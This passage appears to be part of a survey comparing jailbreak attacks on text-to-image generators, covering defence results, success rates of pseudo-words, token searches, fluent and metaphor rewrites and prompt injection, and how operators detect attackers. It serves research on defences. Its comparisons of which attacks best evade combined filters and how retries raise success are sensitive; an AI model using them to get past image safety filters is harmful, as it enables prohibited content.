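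Wang and colleagues tested InGuard on five recent open generators with 10,000 prompts written by a language model, mostly as descriptions of real photographs. They compared it with a conventional pair of prompt and image checkers.

| Measure, range across five generators | No safeguard | Prompt and image checkers | InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that gave no unsafe image | 44.3–56.7% | 97.0–98.8% | 97.9–98.8% |
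| Harmless requests blocked or altered | | 9.3–10.6% | 2.6–4.5% |

InGuard was about as safe and interfered with far fewer harmless requests. It also skipped at least half of the denoising steps for the pictures it stopped midway. The safety score counts a refusal as safe, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Repair alone made 30% to 68% of unsafe pictures safe, depending on the generator, leaving the rest to be blocked.

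The second measure leaves out requests with risky wording that would have produced a safe picture. These may be common. InGuard's prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of all requests that gave a safe picture without any safeguard. InGuard sent many of these to repair instead of refusing them, but the 2.6% to 4.5% does not include users whose pictures were altered unnecessarily. The two systems also used different thresholds for blocking, which accounts for some of InGuard's advantage.

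None of the 10,000 prompts is adversarial, and Wang and colleagues leave resistance to adversarial rewriting for future work. The repair depends on the prompt classifier and on a list of 34 concepts in English and Chinese, so a pseudo-word could get past it if its vectors point in a different direction. The check on the unfinished picture would probably work better against pseudo-words, since it doesn't depend on the wording.

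## 2025 to 2026: cost, reliability and detectability compared

Papers that introduce an attack usually report high success rates. *Groot* (2024), which tests generators with reworded prompts, reports an average of 93.66%. Using macaronic words, Ye and colleagues report rates of up to 92% for sexual content and 90% for violence. When other researchers ran several attacks against the same filters, most success rates fell below 10%.

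### How papers count success

A published success rate depends on the generator, its filters, the judge that decides whether a picture counts, and the number of pictures per prompt. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) counts a success if the prompt passes OpenAI's moderation tool and a judge flags at least one of the pictures. It uses three judges, so the same attack can have three success rates on one generator. The moderation tool is also lenient. In detection tests by Jin and colleagues, it flagged only about half as many harmful and adversarial prompts as GPT-4o-mini did.

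This test counts an attack as a success when the judge flags the picture. If an operator used the same judge as an image checker, it would block every flagged picture and the success rate would be zero.

Allowing several pictures per prompt raises the success rate and also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. LLaVA Guard, one of the three judges, wrongly flagged 4.1% of harmless pictures in Jin and colleagues' tests. At that rate, it would flag at least one of four harmless pictures about 15% of the time.

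Other papers use different measures. *UPAM* (2024) compares the picture with a set of candidate descriptions and counts a success if the correct one ranks near the top, much as the genetic search for a chosen image did. For *Groot*, the researchers labelled all the pictures themselves, which avoids a classifier's errors but leaves the decision to people with an interest in the result. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* reports the change in CLIP score after small edits, which can't be converted into a share of failed pictures. Ye and colleagues' 92% is a best case, so it doesn't predict how the attack would perform against another defence.

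The same attack can work better against some defences than others. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025) tested one attack on three protected systems. It worked well against Safe Latent Diffusion and a safety-trained model, but less well against a system that checks both text and pictures. Small changes to the guidance scale and the picture's shape made little difference.

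In *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) report an average success rate of 85.6% against layered defences across 14 models and 17 safety modules.

### Five attacks against the same two checkers

Jin and colleagues tested five attacks on 400 prohibited requests. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts and Multihead Detector checked the pictures. GPT-4o then judged whether the pictures that got through were harmful, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. The table gives the results as ranges across seven generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Flux.

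| Type of attack | Passed both checkers | Harmful according to GPT-4o | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-guided prompt, concept search | 0.5–0.75% | 0.5–0.75% | 0–0.5% |
| Embedding-guided prompt, gradient search | 4.25–5.25% | 4.25–5.25% | 4.0–5.0% |
| Black-box token search | 6.75–8.25% | 6.75–8.25% | 6.25–8.25% |
| Fluent rewrite, substituted words | 49.75–52.25% | 1.75–6.0% | 1.25–5.5% |
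| Fluent rewrite, scene described in parts | 54.0–58.5% | 4.75–8.25% | 4.25–8.0% |

A fluent rewrite restates the request in ordinary language and is usually written by a language model. The black-box token search replaces sensitive words with strings found by trial and error, so it is a token-level perturbation.

The most successful attack had a human-verified success rate of 8.25%, or 33 of the 400 prompts. With a sample this size, its true rate could be from about 6% to 11%.

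Rewrites passed both checkers about seven times as often as the token search but were no more successful at producing harmful pictures. Jin and colleagues suggest that people often disagreed with the automatic checks, but people confirmed about 93% of the pictures that GPT-4o had flagged. Their figures suggest that the main loss came earlier, when GPT-4o classified as harmless about 90% of the pictures from rewrites that had passed both checkers.

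The image checker doesn't account for this gap either. In Jin and colleagues' separate tests, it caught 53.5% of harmful pictures. If it did the same here, the two rewriting attacks would have produced harmful pictures only about 9% and 14% of the time before the check. Most of the rewrites must therefore have lost the prohibited content. For example, if a service forbids butterflies, a language model might rewrite "a butterfly on a branch" as "a small creature with colourful wings on a branch". The new prompt would pass the prompt checker, but the generator could draw a bird instead of a butterfly.

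By contrast, few of the prompts from the embedding-guided method and the token search got through, but every one that did produced a picture that GPT-4o judged harmful. Jin and colleagues attribute the concept search's very low rate to stray tokens, which a language model easily notices. They don't explain why the first two columns match perfectly, which is surprising for three attacks on seven generators. Earlier evidence suggests that prompts developed on CLIP often fail on newer models such as Flux. The searches may have discarded prompts that didn't work, or the experiment may have counted failed pictures as blocked.

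The human figures can't be higher than the automatic ones. Jin and colleagues counted a success only if both GPT-4o and a majority of the annotators judged the picture harmful, according to their supplement. Human review therefore couldn't add any harmful pictures that GPT-4o had missed.

### What the same requests would do without an attack

The attack table has no row for plain requests, but the earlier detection tests allow a rough estimate of their success rate. GPT-4o-mini's catch rates across the eight request categories average 83%, so about 17% of plain requests would pass the prompt checker. If all of these produced harmful pictures and the image checker caught 53.5% of them, about 8% of plain requests would succeed, which matches the best attack in the table.

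The estimate is uncertain because Jin and colleagues list separate instructions for the prompt checker in the attack tests, and different instructions could change how many prompts it catches. But the estimate agrees with their finding that adding gibberish to a harmful prompt can make it easier to detect. A fair test of an attack would include the unaltered prompts.

The low success rates also have a drawback for honest users, since GPT-4o-mini flagged about 14% of harmless prompts in the detection tests. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes wrongly rejecting harmless prompts as a common side effect of efforts to make generators safer.

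The choice of generator mattered much less than the choice of checker. Averaged over the five attacks, the bypass rate was between 23.4% and 24.6% on every generator, with SDXL the lowest. Human-verified success ranged from 3.75% on SDXL to 5.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Jin and colleagues nevertheless describe Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL as more vulnerable than newer models, saying that more attacks got through.

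### Pseudo-words against word lists, rewrites against classifiers

In the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, first against one filter at a time and then against four together. They used 700 requests, 50 from each of 14 categories. The table gives the average risk ratio, again allowing two pictures per prompt. NSFW-I and Q16 are image checkers.

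| Attack | Word list | Text classifier | NSFW-I | Q16 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 19% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Embedding-guided prompt, gradient search | 64% | 23% | 76% | 58% | 5% |
| Black-box token search | 17% | 40% | 71% | 53% | 9% |
| Fluent rewrite, scene described in parts | 10% | 27% | 75% | 56% | 3% |
| Fluent rewrite, substituted words | 22% | 27% | 75% | 57% | 5% |
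| Fluent rewrite, metaphor | 41% | 52% | 79% | 54% | 25% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pseudo-words get past word lists and fluent rewrites get past text classifiers, and the best attack in each column supports this. The gradient search produces strings that get past the word list but still resemble the original words in CLIP's features, which the text classifier uses. Against that classifier, the attack does only four points better than a plain request. A metaphor leaves less of the original meaning for the classifier to detect.

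The pattern fits two particular attacks better than it fits pseudo-words and rewrites in general. The token search also makes pseudo-words, but it got past the word list less often than two of the three kinds of rewrite. It also did better against the text classifier than the two rewriting attacks that don't use metaphor.

The metaphor attack comes from *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, which shares four authors with the benchmark. The attack's average against all four filters also combines very different success rates. It succeeded with 60% of requests for suggestive pictures but only 6% of those for political figures or bloody scenes.

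Zhang and colleagues built the word list from the benchmark's own prompts, so it fits them unusually well. It contains ordinary words such as "dark", "store" and "action", and would block "a butterfly in a dark forest". An operator would probably need a shorter list, which would let more plain requests through and give attackers fewer words to avoid.

The sample of 700 also appears unrepresentative. In a separate test on the full benchmark, 8.9% of plain requests got past all four filters and produced prohibited content, compared with almost none in the sample. Most of the difference comes from the word list, which let through 11.9% of requests in the full benchmark but 2% in the sample. The other filters gave similar results in both. Zhang and colleagues say they chose the prompts at random, but they may have drawn them from requests that the word list already blocked. In that case, the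 last column shows how often an attack makes a blocked request succeed.

Jin and colleagues tested four of the same five attacks. Their human-verified success rates, averaged over the seven generators, were 4.6% for the gradient search, 7.5% for the token search, and 3.5% and 6.1% for the two kinds of rewrite. The same four attacks succeeded between 3% and 9% of the time against Zhang and colleagues' combined filters. The token search had the highest success rate of the four in both tests. Because the two groups used different checkers, prompts and counting rules, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that these attacks seldom get past combined filters.

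### Wrong pictures and prohibited pictures

In *RT2I-Bench*, Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2026) report a much higher success rate, more than 60% for their most effective attacks on most of the generators they tested. The benchmark covers misaligned pictures (which don't match the prompt), targeted pictures (which show something the attacker chose) and toxic ones. It also compares how stealthy the attacks are and how well they transfer between models.

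Most of the difference from the earlier figures probably comes from the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants only a misaligned picture, such as a butterfly in place of a bird, just has to disturb the generator, because the picture contains nothing a content filter is meant to block. Other tests without a filter, such as those of ATM in Du's thesis, also gave high success rates. An attacker who wants a prohibited picture has to keep enough of the prompt's original meaning for the generator to draw the picture, while hiding that meaning from the checkers.

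Glentis and colleagues also released a collection of prompts that work on a wide range of systems, with 1,439 for misaligned or targeted images and 173 for toxic ones. The researchers chose these prompts because they worked, so these counts aren't success rates and give little indication of how often a new prompt would transfer. The collection does show that many adversarial prompts work on more than one model.

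The 60% also refers to the best attacks, and a benchmark's best attacks could reach that rate even if most of its attacks succeeded 10% of the time. Jin and colleagues' 8.25% is also the highest rate for any attack, but their test used two checkers and prohibited requests. The results are therefore compatible. Generators are easy to mislead, but a strict filter makes prohibited content harder to get.

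What counts as stealth also depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who tampers with another person's prompt has to make a change that the person won't notice, such as substituting a look-alike letter, while one who wants a prohibited picture writes the whole prompt and only has to hide its meaning from the operator.

### Repeated attempts

A success rate of 8% may sound low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

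$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.08$ and $k=10$, this gives $1-0.92^{10}\approx0.57$, or 57%. After 28 attempts it passes 90%.

The benchmark results don't justify this calculation for a single prompt. About 8% of the many prompts tested worked, which could mean that every prompt works 8% of the time or that a few prompts work almost every time and the rest never do. The table shows the expected results of ten attempts with a randomly chosen prompt in four cases with the same average success rate.

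| How the average of 8% arises | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Every prompt works 8% of the time | 57% |
| Half the prompts work 16% of the time, the rest never | 41% |
| One prompt in ten works 80% of the time, the rest never | 10% |
| 8% of the prompts always work, the rest never | 8% |

For a given average, equal chances give the highest result, so 57% is an upper limit if the attempts with each prompt are independent.

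The chances of success probably differ between prompts. A word list that blocks a prompt once will block it every time. A new seed helps only if the prompt passes the text check and the picture varies from seed to seed. Results for TEOI, the attack by Du and colleagues, showed large differences of this kind between prompts. *ProTIP* estimates a separate probability of failure for each prompt, which this calculation needs.

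An attacker can also try ten different prompts for the same picture. The chance of success may then be closer to 57%, but all ten could still fail if the filter is strict about the subject. The metaphor attack's success rates of 60% and 6% in different categories suggest that the subject has a large effect.

*GenBreak* (2025), which trains a language model to write adversarial prompts, tested transfer to commercial services by trying 100 randomly chosen prompts per method and category, once each. The paper concludes that a few attempts are enough to obtain a harmful picture. This is plausible for someone who draws new prompts from the same collection, but trying each prompt once can't show how often a particular prompt would work if repeated.

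### Queries, computing time and access

Token-level perturbations vary most in the compute they need. The query-free suffix attack never runs the generator, while the guided search for spelling errors by Gao and colleagues may need about 300 pictures. Generating that many takes about 14 minutes with Stable Diffusion 1.4, at 2.7 seconds per picture, and more than five hours with Z-Image, at 62 seconds per picture. An older attack that needed 10,000 queries would take 7.5 hours with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and about a week with Z-Image, assuming one picture per query.

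*Antelope* (2024) similarly describes attacks that use the generator in their search as resource-intensive. It finds the suffix attack more efficient but says its images match the intended one poorly. That is expected, because the attack is designed only to spoil or remove content.

To craft an embedding-guided prompt, an attacker usually needs a copy of a text encoder and a graphics processor, but does not need to query the target until the end. Jin and colleagues say that heavy computation and the need for model weights make such attacks less practical. The need for weights matters less when the encoder is public. An embedding input has stricter requirements, because the attacker has to load a vector into the running model.

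Nonce words can be the cheapest of all when someone builds them by hand, as Millière did. Ye and colleagues' automated search costs more.

An attacker needs only a language model and access to the generator's text box to use a fluent rewrite. Jin and colleagues describe the two rewriting attacks they tested as low-resource. In *Groot*'s comparison with a black-box token search, nearly all the rewritten prompts passed the safety filters at every query limit tested. That result covers only whether prompts passed the filters, so it doesn't show that few queries are enough to get the intended picture. Other rewriting methods need more computation up front. *GenBreak* first trains its language model against open generators with filters attached, and each new prompt then takes little computation.

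In prompt injection, the attacker has to place text or a picture where the system will read it, and often can't see whether the attack worked. Altering a reference picture also takes a gradient search. Adding a faint logo takes very little computation, but the attacker has to run an image service that people use.

### Prompts and accounts that look suspicious

Many papers measure stealth by perplexity, which *UPAM* computes with the language model GPT-2. *AutoPrompt* (2025) reports that its readable prompts had the lowest perplexity of the attacks it compared, while rival methods left meaningless tokens or banned words in theirs. It also reports that prompts developed against one protected model worked more than 40% of the time on three others, the best transfer rate it found.

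Perplexity is a poor way to detect attacks, however, because ordinary keyword lists also score high. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 2,587 for I2P and 86 for their own polished prompts, while prompts from the genetic search for a chosen image scored 872. The scores may not be strictly comparable, and a few extreme prompts could have raised the I2P average, so these figures don't show how many users' prompts a threshold would block.

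The operator can also look at an account's history. *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2025) says that operators can easily detect the repeated queries many earlier attacks need, and its attack uses transfer to reduce them. Finished prompts also add blocked requests to that history. At Jin and colleagues' average rates, 100 prompts from the token search would lead to about 92 blocked requests. The same number from the more successful of the two rewriting attacks would lead to about 44 blocked requests, 50 harmless pictures and six harmful ones. An operator who counts blocked requests would therefore notice the token search sooner.

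The user is the person most likely to notice a misaligned picture, but may not find the cause, especially if it is a look-alike letter or an instruction hidden in someone else's material.

### The six families side by side

The table's reliability column gives two sets of results for prohibited content. The first is human-verified success in Jin and colleagues' test, averaged over seven generators, and the second is success against Zhang and colleagues' four combined filters. Where a set has several figures, each is for a different attack in the family. The two tests count success differently, so only figures from the same test can be compared directly. "No comparable data" means neither test covers the family.

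| Family | Cost and access | Reliability | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce words | A text box. No queries to build one by hand, but some to check it. No comparable data on computing time. | No comparable data | Word lists miss them, and a rule against unknown words would catch them. No comparable data on bypass rates. |
| Token-level perturbations | A text box, and often a public encoder. From no queries to thousands. | 7.5%; 9% | The two checkers blocked about 92% of black-box search prompts. Repeated queries may expose the account. |
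| Embedding-guided prompts | Usually a copy of a text encoder and a graphics processor. Few or no queries to the target. | 0.25% and 4.6%; 5% | Good at passing a word list. The two checkers blocked at least 94%. |
| Embedding inputs | Control of the running model, or a service that loads embedding files. About two hours of computing in one case. | No comparable data | No text to check, so the picture is the main evidence. No comparable data on bypass rates. |
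| Fluent rewrites | A text box and a language model. Some methods train the model first. | 3.5% and 6.1%; 3%, 5% and 25% | About half passed the two checkers, mostly with harmless pictures. |
| Prompt injection | A way to place material that the system reads. No comparable data on queries or computing time. | No comparable data | The user may see a wrong picture without finding the cause. No comparable data on bypass rates. |
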